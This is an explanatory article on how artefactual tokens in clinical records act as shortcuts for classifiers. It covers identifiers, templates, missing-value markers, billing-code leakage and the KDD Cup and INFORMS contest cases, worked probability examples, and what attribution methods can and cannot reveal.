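# Artefactual tokens as shortcuts in clinical machine learning, and what attribution methods reveal about them

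## Artefactual tokens, shortcut learning and attribution

A clinical classifier is a program that uses a patient's record to make a prediction, such as whether the patient has pneumonia or will die before leaving hospital. Researchers build one by fitting it to thousands of old records with known outcomes. Besides facts about patients, those records contain identifiers, headings, codes and blanks that come from how the hospital keeps its files. Some of these happen to correlate with the outcome, so a classifier can score well by relying on them while learning little about illness. Attribution methods, which give each part of the input a number for its contribution to a prediction, are one way to detect this.

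Take an invented record, meant for a classifier that predicts death during the hospital stay:

> ID: IC-20417 | Sex: F | Age: 71 | Temperature: missing | HISTORY OF PRESENT ILLNESS: Seen by Dr. ___. Three days of fever, now confused and short of breath. Potassium 5.6. | Codes: J18.9, Z51.5

| Part of the record | Where it comes from | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 71, fever, confused, short of breath, 5.6 | the patient | clinical signal |
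| IC- | the desk that opened the file | artefactual |
| the heading, colons and vertical bars | a note template and an export program | artefactual |
| ___ | privacy software that took out the doctor's name | artefactual |
| missing | nobody charted a temperature | artefactual, though arguably |
| F | the patient | a real attribute, open to misuse |
| J18.9 (pneumonia), Z51.5 (palliative care) | billing staff, after discharge | about the patient, but known too late |

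A *token* is one unit of model input, such as a word, word piece, punctuation mark, code or field value. A token is *artefactual* if it comes from how the record was made, stored or processed rather than from the patient's condition. *Clinical signal* is the part of the input that reflects the patient's condition and would still predict the outcome in another hospital or another year.

The word "missing" shows why the definition of clinical signal needs its second half. Staff often measure something because they suspect trouble, so a gap in the chart can be evidence about the patient. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024) call this "informative missingness" in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, and point out that clinicians disagree about what is worth measuring, even within one specialty. What a gap means therefore depends on local habit, and may be different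 in another hospital.

### From record to tokens

Free-text notes are the simplest to tokenise. Software splits the text into words and word pieces, so an identifier like IC-20417 usually becomes several tokens. Models accept a limited number of tokens at once. In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Mu and Chen (2026) use one text encoder that takes 512 tokens and another that takes 4,096. Because hospital discharge notes are routinely longer, Mu and Chen cut each note into overlapping chunks. The artefacts they list in such notes include templates, section headers, separators, repeated boilerplate and the coding patterns of a particular institution, all of which take up tokens that could have described symptoms.

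In coded electronic health records (EHRs), a hospital stay is a time-ordered list of diagnoses, drugs and measurements, and the designers decide how to turn each event into tokens. *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models* (2026) compares two schemes. Joint encoding gives every event a single token. Factorised encoding gives it two or more: one for the concept and others for its attributes, including the range a value falls in and the event's stage in the hospital's workflow. Both schemes sort numbers into ten bins per concept, which loses detail. *Representation Before Training* (2026) gives the example of potassium values of 5.5 and 7.0, which are both too high but carry different risks to the heart. A ten-bin scheme will probably put them in the same bin, and nothing later in training can recover the difference. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic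 health records* (2026) places administrative facts at the beginning of each stay, where a start-of-sequence marker is followed by age, sex, race, ethnicity and type of admission.

A language model needs table rows written out as text, a step that researchers call serialisation. *LLM4CKD* (2026), on screening for chronic kidney disease, writes them both as a list of pairs ("History of hypertension: Yes") and as sentences ("The patient has a history of hypertension"), which express the same facts in different tokens. *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders* (2025) writes out a patient's whole history under headings, with demographics first and visits in reverse order, and also in the structured data formats JSON, XML and YAML. Some of these formats use more tokens for brackets and tags, which leaves less room for the patient's history under a fixed token limit.

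### The MIMIC database

Much research on clinical classifiers uses MIMIC (the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), a database of records from one hospital, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Access is free, but users must take a course and sign an agreement. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) estimate that thousands of studies have used it.

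The two most important versions are MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. MIMIC-III covers 38,597 adults in intensive care between 2001 and 2012 (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*, 2016). MIMIC-IV adds patients from the emergency department, and its version 3.1 covers 364,627 people and 546,028 hospital stays from 2008 to 2022 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, *MIMIC-IV*, 2024). A companion free-text dataset, *MIMIC-IV-Note* (2023), contains 331,794 discharge summaries and about 2.3 million radiology reports.

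Before release, the curators remove information that could identify patients, which both removes artefacts and creates them. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, replace each patient's identifier with a random number, which would remove a telltale prefix such as IC-. They also shift each patient's dates by an offset specific to that patient, which preserves the intervals between them. They replace names and places in the notes with three underscores, whereas the older MIMIC-III notes have bracketed marks of the form [**...**]. MIMIC-III also lists some patients as more than 300 years old, because its curators disguised the age of everyone over 89 to comply with privacy law. A listed age of over 300 is therefore an artefact that reliably indicates a very old patient.

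### Shortcut learning and the same-hospital test

During training, the classifier produces a score for a record, and an algorithm compares the score with the known outcome (the *label*) and adjusts the classifier's internal weights to reduce the error. These steps repeat many times over many records. Nothing in the procedure distinguishes a medical reason for the score, such as fever, from an accidental feature of the records, such as IC-.

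Lasko and colleagues describe a classifier as estimating P(*Y* | *O*), the probability of an outcome *Y* given everything on record, *O*. Ideally, it would estimate P(*Y* | *C*, *E*), where *C* and *E* are the true causes and effects of the disease, but nobody observes those directly. What staff record, and how and when they record it, depends on the site, so *O* also carries information about the site. A powerful enough model will use that information. For example, a blood test done on a Sunday or ordered by a particular physician can shift the prediction.

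Earlier researchers had described this problem under several names, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's posture. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) combined this work into a general account in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. In their toy example, a small network learns to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy falls to chance when the researchers move the shapes, because it had learned location rather than shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons are smaller and have fewer of them. As long as every test picture comes from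 the same source as the training pictures, researchers can't tell from the test results which of the three rules the network learned.

Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the model relies on location because training favours whatever is easy to learn. Once a simple predictor works, learning more does little to reduce the error as it is usually measured, and the usual optimisation methods tend towards simple functions anyway. They also warn that larger datasets rarely solve the problem.

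A *shortcut* is a rule that works on the training data and on similar test data but fails when the circumstances that produced it change. An artefactual token can be an input to such a rule but is not itself a shortcut, since a record may contain many artefactual tokens that the classifier does not use.

Clinical models are usually tested on a random sample of the same hospital's records, held out from training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the intensive care desk begins its files with the prefix IC-, and that 80% of the patients who died have such a file, compared with 10% of the survivors. A random split roughly preserves those proportions, so a rule that uses only the prefix will do about as well on the test set as in training.

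Researchers usually report how well a model predicts as the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the model ranks a random positive case (here, a patient who died) above a random negative one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of all pairs, the patient who died has the prefix and the survivor lacks it. The two tie in another 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, which adds 0.13. The AUROC is therefore 0.85, which would look respectable in a journal. At a hospital where clerks assign prefixes alphabetically, it would be about 0.5.

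AUROC is preferable to plain accuracy here because only 2.0% of the MIMIC-IV admissions that Ramadan and colleagues studied ended in death. A program that predicts survival for everybody is right 98% of the time, but its AUROC is 0.5. However, AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it can't be used to tell which tokens produced that ranking.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Lasko and colleagues trace the problem in medicine to 1961, when the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease failed on outside data. They count a later year at the same hospital as a new site. They report that adding a second hospital's records to the training data restores performance there, but that the model may again be close to random at a third. A drop in performance at a new hospital can have causes other than a shortcut. The disease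 may be more or less common there, or the laboratory may use different codes for the same test. The model may also have fitted chance patterns in its training records, which would already have shown up in a proper test on held-out records from the original hospital.

Lasko and colleagues also resist the idea that a model which uses such patterns is cheating. A radiologist wants to know who ordered the film and why, and Lasko and colleagues see no reason why a model that can infer this should not use it. Their argument has some force, since the prefix does help in the hospital with the IC- files. But it helps only until somebody reorganises the desk, and it conveys that the patient is in intensive care, which the doctor on the ward already knows.

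### Label leakage and patient attributes

*Label leakage* is input that is available only because the outcome is already known or decided. Ramadan and colleagues illustrate it with a hypothetical patient who arrives with unspecified abdominal pain that turns out to be appendicitis, develops septic shock, has a cardiac arrest, and dies several days after admission. The first day's record would show only abdominal pain, but a classifier trained on the final billing codes is also given the code for cardiac arrest. In MIMIC-IV, trained staff assign these codes after reviewing the signed notes. Using the codes alone, Ramadan and colleagues reached an AUROC of about 0.97 on later patients from the same hospital.

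Leaked input can be true of the patient. The palliative care code in the invented record would be associated with death in Boston and in most other places, so a test at a second hospital might well miss the problem. The model would fail at the bedside on day one, when the field is still empty. Some leaks, however, are also artefacts. Lasko and colleagues describe a dataset in which one source supplies mostly positive cases and another mostly negative ones. If the patients are numbered source by source, starting with the mostly positive one, a low patient number predicts the disease.

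*A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023) argues that avoiding leakage takes more nuance than the standard "no time machine" rule, under which, roughly, a model should use no information from after the moment of prediction. For example, doctors may start antibiotics for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone formally records the diagnosis. A model that predicts sepsis from the antibiotics follows this rule, but its prediction comes too late to be of much use. Leakage also occurs outside medicine. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) found it in 17 fields, where it affected 294 papers.

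Misusing real patient attributes such as sex is a different problem. Sex is a fact about the patient and is sometimes medically relevant. The objection to using it is often about fairness, and that objection can apply even where the correlation holds in every hospital. Geirhos and colleagues accordingly treat only some fairness problems as shortcut learning. One they include is an Amazon hiring tool that favoured men. Removing applicants' names would not have helped, because the model could infer gender from the names of women's colleges.

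In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly various attributes are associated with the label and how easily a model can recover them from the data. The attributes of greatest concern were often not about the patient. In two of three tasks on stigmatising language in medical notes, clinical specialty was more closely associated with the label than race or sex. Yet the obstetrics and gynaecology patients in those notes were all women, and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. A token that names the clinic can therefore stand in for sex or race, which makes it hard to separate artefacts cleanly from patient attributes.

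### The appeal of attribution

An *attribution method* takes a model, one record and one prediction, and returns a number for each token. For the invented record, it might give +0.31 to IC-, +0.12 to "confused" and something near zero to F. The number is positive if the token raised the predicted risk and negative if it lowered it; methods differ in how they calculate it. People had high hopes for attribution, which uses the records already at hand and identifies particular tokens. If the largest number is on a file prefix, a doctor with no training in statistics can see that something is wrong. Testing the model at a second hospital, by contrast, requires that hospital's data, and a lower score there does not reveal the cause.

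Lasko and colleagues describe a 2015 model with readable weights in which asthma appeared to lower the risk of death from pneumonia, because patients with asthma were more likely to go straight to intensive care. They credit readable models with revealing this pattern in the data, but criticise the decision to correct the weight for asthma by hand. In their view the weight was right for predicting survival with hospital care, as the model did, but wrong for predicting survival at home, which its users had in mind. Mu and Chen make a related criticism of LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, the standard attribution methods for text. These methods identify the words that matter but not how the model uses them. For instance, a section heading could score highly because the model uses it as a mark of one hospital's template, or because the model uses it to interpret the symptoms underneath.

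## How record format comes to predict the diagnosis

A file prefix or a heading can predict a diagnosis only if something linked the two before training began. Usually, someone made a reasonable decision about how to collect, number or store records, and it happened to affect sick and healthy patients differently. People make such decisions at every stage, from choosing the hospitals to cleaning the data for the last time.

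### Pooled sources and blocks of identifiers

A team that studies a rare disease often takes its cases from a specialist clinic and its controls, the patients without the disease, from another hospital. If the clinic's software writes a date as 03-MAR and the other hospital's writes it as 3/3, the date format separates cases from controls perfectly. *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (2023), which deals with clinical notes from several institutions, calls this confounding by provenance.

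The problem remains when the sources' labels overlap. *Development of Hybrid Deep Learning Systems* pools two collections of ultrasound scans. One holds 5,000 images, of which 3,574 show malignant nodules, and the other holds 1,905 images, all benign. A program that recognises only the collection, and labels every image in the larger one malignant and every image in the smaller one benign, is right on (3,574 + 1,905) / 6,905 = 79.35% of the images. Five of the eleven networks in the study did worse than that. Accuracy on the pooled images can't show whether any of the networks used the source. Anyone who pools clinical notes can calculate the same baseline by counting the labels in each source.

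Identifiers can carry the same information, as in Lasko and colleagues' example of patients numbered source by source. Numbers issued in order of arrival also carry it if a registry enrols its cases in spring and its controls in autumn. Shuffling the records before training doesn't remove this information, because each number stays with its record. In *Breast Cancer Identification*, Perlich, Melville and colleagues list predictive information in the patient identifier among the most important parts of their winning entry to a 2008 data-mining contest.

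### Staff workflow

Staff test and treat sicker patients more, so these patients' records contain more entries. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care and whose general health anaesthetists had graded. Patients in class 4, who have severe disease, had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results and 6.85 times as many days with medication orders as patients in the healthiest class. The length of a serialised record could therefore indicate how ill the patient is, regardless of the results it contains.

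The time of a test is also informative. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, a review, explains that hospital staff usually draw blood in the early morning so that results are ready for the ward round three or four hours later. A sample taken at another hour may mean that somebody was worried about the patient. The review reports that the time of day staff order a test predicts death, sometimes better than the result does. Such patterns have caused errors in research as well as in models. One group attributed a daily rhythm in the glucose readings of critically ill patients to the body clock, but later work traced at least part of it to more intensive sampling of the sicker patients.

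Drenkow and colleagues audited a table of 34,386 intensive care records from MIMIC-III and found that many of the attributes a model could most easily recover from the data were markers of missing values. For example, a missing temperature appeared as a negative number, which is impossible for a patient's temperature.

### Text written after the decision

Billing codes are an obvious case of input that arrives too late. Progress notes are harder to deal with, because staff write them throughout the stay. For example, a model that predicts whether a patient will be discharged within 24 hours might be given a note that reads "daughter bringing clothes, rehab bed confirmed". The note has a valid timestamp and doesn't contain the word "discharge", but staff wrote it after the team had decided to discharge the patient.

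*Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) lists the usual precautions: filtering by timestamp, leaving out discharge summaries and deleting explicit discharge terms. None of them would catch a mention of a rehab bed. A longer list of forbidden words would be of limited help, since documentation habits differ between clinicians and institutions, as *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026) points out.

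Late information can also reach a model through a summary field. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) predicts death from the first 48 hours of intensive care. An audit found that an earlier version of the model had received each patient's total length of stay, which nobody knows until the patient leaves. Longer stays were more often fatal, so the field partly revealed the outcome. The new version omits this field, and also omits diagnosis codes because they carry no timestamp.

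Some information, like the antibiotics for sepsis, is available when the model makes its prediction but comes too late for the prediction to be useful. *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025) gives the example of predicting death as staff disconnect a ventilator because the family has decided to withdraw care. The guide recommends changing the outcome being predicted, for instance by counting a transfer to palliative care as well as death, so that the model has to predict an earlier event.

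### Templates, transcripts and filled-in values

Suppose a stroke team writes its notes in a template with the heading STROKE SCALE. The heading is there before anyone examines the patient, and it predicts stroke because the hospital sends patients with suspected stroke to that team. Mu and Chen warn that the formatting of discharge notes can correlate with outcomes in the same way.

Transcription conventions can also predict the diagnosis. In a hypothetical study of depression, an agency transcribes the patients' interviews and keeps every "um" and "[sighs]", while a student transcribes the controls' interviews and leaves these out. A classifier could then detect depression from the square brackets. However, hesitation may be a real symptom. If so, the same token would reflect both the patient's condition and the transcriber's habits, and deleting it would remove both kinds of information.

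Preprocessing can introduce an artefact into records that had none. Suppose 30% of patients have no potassium result, and an analyst fills each gap with the average for the patient's outcome group, which is 4.63 for those who died and 4.17 for those who survived. The laboratory reports potassium to one decimal place, so once the table becomes text, "4.63" appears only in records of patients who died and "4.17" only in records of survivors. A model that learns this pattern can classify those 30% of records correctly without using any clinical information. The same would happen with a measurement unrelated to death, since the averages of two groups almost never agree to every decimal. If the analyst fills the gaps before splitting off the test set, the pattern also inflates the test score. In clinical use, nobody yet knows the patient's outcome, so the gap cannot be filled this way.

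Filling every gap with one overall average from the training records removes this leak, but the repeated value still shows that nobody did the test. More elaborate methods don't necessarily hide missing tests either. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* uses a separate model to fill in missing laboratory values, and acknowledges that the pattern of measurement remains partly accessible to the prediction model.

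### A model with two features

A small calculation shows the effect of such a token in the data. Let the label *Y* be +1 for disease and −1 for no disease, with equal numbers of each. A file prefix *A*, also coded +1 or −1, agrees with the label in 95% of training records, and a clinical finding *C* agrees with it in 80%. Given the label, *A* and *C* are independent, so the finding is equally likely to agree with the label whether or not the prefix does.

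By Bayes' rule, each feature multiplies the odds of disease by a likelihood ratio. A prefix of +1 is 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as common among the sick as among the healthy, and a finding of +1 is 0.80/0.20 = 4 times as common. A value of −1 divides the odds by the same number. Since the classes are balanced, the odds start at 1. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log-odds of disease = ln(19)·*A* + ln(4)·*C* = 2.944*A* + 1.386*C*

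The model predicts disease when this sum is positive. If *A* and *C* disagree, the sum is 1.558 in the direction of *A*, so the prediction always follows the prefix, and the finding affects only the model's confidence.

| | Prefix and finding agree | Prefix and finding disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Share of training records | 77% | 23% |
| Model's confidence in its prediction | 98.7% | 82.6% |
| Correct in training | 98.7% | 82.6% |
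| Share of records at the new site | 50% | 50% |
| Correct at the new site | 80% | 20% |

In training, the model is right whenever the prefix is, which is 95% of the time. If the model is moved to a hospital where the prefix is unrelated to the disease and takes either value equally often, its accuracy falls to 50%, even though the finding is as reliable as before. It is right on 80% of the records where the two features agree and 20% of those where they disagree, and each group makes up half of the records. A rule that used *C* alone would score 80% at both hospitals. The model's confidence doesn't fall with its accuracy. Where the features disagree, it still assigns a probability of 82.6% to an answer that is wrong 80% of the time.

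More generally, if the prefix agrees with the label in a fraction *q* of the new site's records, the model's accuracy there is *q*. The model is less accurate than the finding alone when *q* is below 0.8, and *q* could be close to zero if the new site uses the prefixes the other way round. The AUROC is less sensitive. At the site with the uninformative prefix, it falls from 0.98 to 0.65 but stays above chance because *C* still ranks the patients who share a prefix. With *C* alone, the AUROC would be 0.80 at every site.

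A real record contains more than one finding. If two independent findings of the same quality as *C* both point against the prefix, they contribute 2.773, which isn't quite enough to outweigh it. Three contribute 4.159, which is enough. A strong artefact therefore does the most damage in records with few findings and in cases where the clinical evidence is weak or mixed.

The weights 2.944 and 1.386 are the best possible for the training hospital, and a model that ignored the prefix would be less accurate there.

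### Why training favours easy features

In practice, training can make a model rely on a format token more than the token's statistics justify. Training usually adjusts the weights by *gradient descent*, which moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error. For the model above, each weight changes in proportion to the average, over all records, of the feature's value times the label times the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong answer.

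At the start, both weights are zero and the model gives each answer a probability of one half. The gradient on the prefix's weight has magnitude 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.45, and the gradient on the finding's weight has magnitude 0.5 × (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.30. If staff chart the finding in only a third of the records, and it counts as zero in the rest, the magnitude for the finding drops to 0.10. The magnitude for the prefix stays at 0.45 because the prefix is in every record.

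As the prefix's weight grows, the model's average error shrinks, so the finding's weight gets a smaller push. When the prefix's weight reaches 2.944 and the finding's weight is still zero, the average error is only 0.095. Even a finding that staff chart in every record then gets a push of 0.095 × 0.60 = 0.057, about a fifth of the initial push.

In a model this simple, the delay doesn't matter in the end, because training will reach both correct weights if it runs long enough. A neural network that reads notes has a harder task, because it must work out the finding from text such as "febrile", "T 39.2" and "denies fever" instead of receiving *C* as a number, and it has only the weakened error to learn from.

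Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, how easily a model can extract it from the input. They made artificial data in which one feature matched the label 90% of the time and another 85%, but multiplied the less predictive feature's values by 64 relative to the other's. Nonlinear networks relied on the less predictive feature more than the statistically optimal classifier did, and this bias was stronger in deeper networks. Linear models showed little of it.

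LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove that in one setting a small network learns a shortcut before the true rule. The network is trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each small random batch of records. The true label depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither is useful alone, but a third input agrees with the label most of the time. The network learns to use the third input first, exponentially fast, which then suppresses learning of the true rule. With an amount of data that would be enough to learn the true rule if there were no shortcut, accuracy approaches 100% on records where the shortcut holds and zero where it doesn't.

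The proof requires exceptions to the shortcut to become vanishingly rare as the number of inputs grows. When LaBonte and Muthukumar kept the share of exceptions fixed and large enough, their simulated networks eventually learned the true rule but also kept the shortcut.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) helps explain why it matters that a token is in nearly every record. The paper analyses linear networks mathematically and finds that these networks learn features shared by large groups of training examples faster, and that such features have more influence on the finished model. Its experiments with more complex networks resemble the prefix example. In one training set, a small patch marks 95% of the handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and 5% of those from 5 to 9. In the test set, the patch marks half of each group.

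There is some disagreement about why models prefer shortcuts. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) finds that standard training can prefer a shortcut even when a perfectly reliable feature is available. It attributes this to a tendency to place the class boundary as far as possible from the training examples. Lim and colleagues find that the preference can persist even when they penalise such large margins, so this tendency can't be the whole explanation.

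Gradient descent does not always favour the shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) agrees that shortcuts have an early advantage, but argues that the randomness of small batches favours reliable features in the long run, while training on all the data at once favours shortcuts. However, it defines reliable features as always correct, and few clinical findings are. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares SGD with Muon, a training algorithm that learns features at more even rates. On images of digits with one misleading pixel, Muon did better when the pixel was bright, but SGD did better when it was faint, because SGD's preference for the dominant feature then favoured the digit.

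Most clinical language models are transformers, and *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) suggests that transformers are especially sensitive to availability. Paren trained transformers and simpler networks on artificial features of controlled difficulty. The transformers coped better with features that were often wrong but had more trouble with complicated features. Size may explain some of the difference, since the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters. With only 8,000 examples, both types of network mostly failed to use a perfect but complicated feature when the data also contained five easy ones that were right 60% of the time. With just two features and at least 80,000 examples, both learned to use the better one.

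It would be natural to conclude that hospitals need only collect more data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, show when that works. They treat a network as if it were choosing the shortest total description of its training data, whose length is

cost of describing the rule + *N* × average extra cost of encoding a label with that rule

where *N* is the number of records. When *N* is small, a simple rule wins even if it predicts poorly. As *N* grows, a more complicated rule becomes worth its cost, provided that it predicts better. More data can therefore rescue a model from a crude shortcut that is less accurate than the medicine.

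More records from the same hospital would not help the model with the prefix. The prefix is both simpler than the finding and more accurate in training, so by this formula *C* alone would never become the better choice, however many records were added. More data can even do harm. Marty and colleagues gave each source of images its own set of small watermarks, which are useful for prediction but take many examples to learn. Their theory predicts that a network will ignore such marks when data is limited and exploit them once it has enough, and their experiments on coloured digits matched this prediction. The clinical equivalent would be a combination of template quirks that a model can use to identify a hospital only after training on a great many of its notes.

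### When a format token is legitimate information

Drenkow and colleagues' audit ranks attributes by how easy they are to read and how well they predict the label. They note that an attribute with high scores on both is useful if it is causally relevant to the task, so a token that scores high is not necessarily a fault in the data. They leave it to people with medical knowledge to decide which attributes are causally relevant.

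A test order is the best candidate for a legitimate predictor. A doctor who orders a blood culture has seen the patient and may have noticed something that nobody wrote down. Using the order is justified if it is on record when the model makes its prediction and doctors will keep ordering cultures for the same reasons. The IC- prefix is also on record by then, but it depends on how a desk is organised, which can change. The average potassium of the patients who died is not available at the time of prediction.

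An order for a culture may be stronger evidence of sepsis at one hospital than at another. Suppose that doctors at one hospital order a culture for 60% of patients with sepsis and 10% of the others. The order multiplies the odds of sepsis by 6. A second hospital requires a culture for every fever, so 90% of patients with sepsis and 60% of the others have one, and the order multiplies the odds by only 1.5. A model trained at the first hospital would overstate the odds fourfold for every patient with a culture at the second, even if the doctors at both hospitals were equally good at recognising sepsis. The model would make the same error at the first hospital if that hospital later adopted the protocol.

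Unlike the prefix, the order for a culture still predicts the diagnosis in the same direction at the second hospital, but its weight needs to change. Developers can estimate the new weight from local records if they know that the model uses the order as well as the culture's result.

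## Cases in identifiers, codes and administrative fields

Developers can re-estimate a weight or delete a telltale field only once they know that their model depends on it. In the best-documented cases from structured data, researchers learned this by plotting the records, reading the database's documentation or comparing models. Attribution methods were usually applied later to illustrate a known problem, and in several cases they weren't used at all.

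### The patient identifier in the 2008 KDD Cup

In 2008, Siemens ran the KDD Cup, an annual data-mining contest, on breast cancer detection. The company's software had marked suspicious spots on the mammograms of 1,712 patients, 118 of whom had cancer. It described each spot by 117 numbers, whose meaning Siemens did not explain. When Perlich and colleagues plotted the spots against the patients' ID numbers, they found that the IDs fell into separate ranges with very different rates of cancer.

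| Patient ID | Patients | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| below 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| 4,000,000 to 4,870,000 | 21 | 86% |
| above 4,870,000 | 1,023 | 0% |

The pattern also held in the contest's test data. Perlich and colleagues guessed that the ranges stood for different institutions, perhaps a screening service and a cancer clinic. The organisers later explained that they had combined examples from different time periods to get more cancers.

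How much the ID helped depended on the task. One task was to rank the spots by how likely they were to be malignant, scored by the share of cancer patients found at 0.2 to 0.3 false alarms per image. Averaged over that range, a linear model found 83.4% of these patients without the ID and 88.2% with it (scores of 0.0834 and 0.0882 out of a possible 0.1). The other task was to list as many patients as possible who certainly had no cancer, and a single mistake disqualified the entry. Models without the ID typically put a patient with cancer among the first 200 or so, while models with it first did so at around the 1,100th patient. The team submitted a list of 1,020. About 970 of the test patients had IDs in the cancer-free top range, so most of the list could have been compiled from the IDs alone.

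However, the 83.4% baseline may also depend on information about the source. Perlich and colleagues suspected that the 117 image features contained such information, for instance through differences in how the machines were calibrated. They tested this by training a model to predict a patient's ID range from those features, using only non-cancerous spots so that the presence of cancer couldn't affect the prediction. The model identified the lowest range with an AUROC of 0.865 and the highest with 0.75. Any reasonable model could therefore have learned something about the source without using the IDs, and Perlich and colleagues concluded that every contestant's results were probably inflated.

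Attribution played no part in this discovery and probably would not have helped. Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009) remark in their later account, *Medical Data Mining*, that a patient ID is not a variable one would naturally put into a model of malignancy, and an attribution method gives no score to a field that the model never receives. It would have scored the 117 features, but nobody could tell from a high score on an unexplained number that the number reflects a machine's calibration. A language model given the whole record as text, however, would also receive the ID, and could separate the four ranges by the number's length and first few digits. A large attribution score on the ID tokens would then be easy to notice.

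Rosset and colleagues also ask whether using the ID was necessarily wrong. If the ranges had stood for regions with different cancer rates, a model for use across those regions could legitimately have used them, although a direct indicator of region would have been better. In the contest data, however, patients seem to have ended up in a range because they had cancer, so a model should not use the ID.

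### Deleted diagnoses in the INFORMS contest

The same team won a second medical contest that year, run by the data-mining section of INFORMS, a professional society for operations research. Contestants had to identify the records of patients who had caught pneumonia in hospital. Because the diagnosis codes contained the answer, the organisers removed those for pneumonia and left the rest of each record unchanged.

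This created a new artefact. Each hospital record could hold up to four diagnosis codes, plus a flag that distinguished medical entries from accounting entries. If pneumonia had been the only diagnosis, the record was still flagged as medical but now listed no diagnosis. In the test data, every such record was a positive case. Rosset and colleagues estimate that this trace alone gave an AUROC of 0.84, slightly better than the runner-up's 0.83. Their own winning entry reached 0.88.

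They found the trace by exploring the data and included it as an input. When they removed that input, the model still reached 0.88, apparently because their software for constructing features from the linked tables had captured the trace in another form. A team that knew nothing about the deletions could have benefited from them in the same way. The 0.88 therefore does not estimate performance on clean data.

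A logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.80 when it received the number of diagnosis codes as an ordinary number, and 0.88 when it received the same count as a set of categories. The categories let the model give "no codes" its own weight, whereas with an ordinary number the predicted risk can only rise or fall steadily as codes are added. Rosset and colleagues point out that such a large gain from such a small change should have made a modeller suspicious, as should the strange relationship it implies between the number of diagnoses and the risk of pneumonia.

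Nobody reported using attribution here either, but it would have suited this artefact better than the one in the mammograms. A high attribution score for an empty diagnosis list is odd enough for a doctor to question, provided the method scores empty fields.

### Billing codes from the same admission

The documentation of both MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV includes a warning against using an admission's diagnosis billing codes to predict outcomes of that admission. To check whether researchers followed this advice, Ramadan and colleagues reviewed 100 prediction studies based on the two databases, chosen by citations per year. Of these, 92 predicted something about the current admission, and 37 of the 92 used that admission's codes as input.

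The three models that Ramadan and colleagues trained on the codes alone had an AUROC of about 0.97 and predicted death in hospital better than published models that also had many other features from the same patients' records. Ramadan and colleagues deliberately left out vital signs, laboratory results and drugs, so they give no score for a model that has everything except the codes. Their results show that the codes are enough for a very high score, but not how much the score of each of the 37 published models would fall without them.

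Ramadan and colleagues then looked at which codes mattered most. In the logistic regression, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, brain death by 113 and palliative care by 98. The other two models, which combine many decision trees, ranked palliative care and do-not-resuscitate orders highly. These are importance scores for a whole model, not attributions for one patient. They illustrated a leak that the team already suspected from the way hospitals produce the codes, and that is obvious in the code for brain death.

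The lower-ranked entries are harder to interpret. Transient visual loss multiplied the odds of death by 96 and acute sinusitis by 37, although neither is a plausible cause of death. Ramadan and colleagues attribute such entries to rare codes that happened to be more common among the patients who died. One of the tree models ranked a superficial injury to the cornea 17th. They suggest that doctors take the time to document minor conditions when a patient is stable, so the code would indicate a low risk. But the importance measure for that model doesn't show whether a code raised or lowered the predicted risk. This code might equally have raised it, because heavily sedated patients on ventilators can't blink properly and are prone to corneal injuries. A ranking of this kind can identify codes to investigate, but it can't show which explanation is right.

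Keeping only the codes that the hospital marks as "present on admission" doesn't solve the problem, Ramadan and colleagues explain, because coders add that mark after they have assigned the codes. The length of the code list can also be informative. According to *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation*, codes for emergency patients may cover only the complaint that brought them in, while those for inpatients may include unrelated chronic diseases. A short list could therefore reflect the type of visit rather than the patient's good health.

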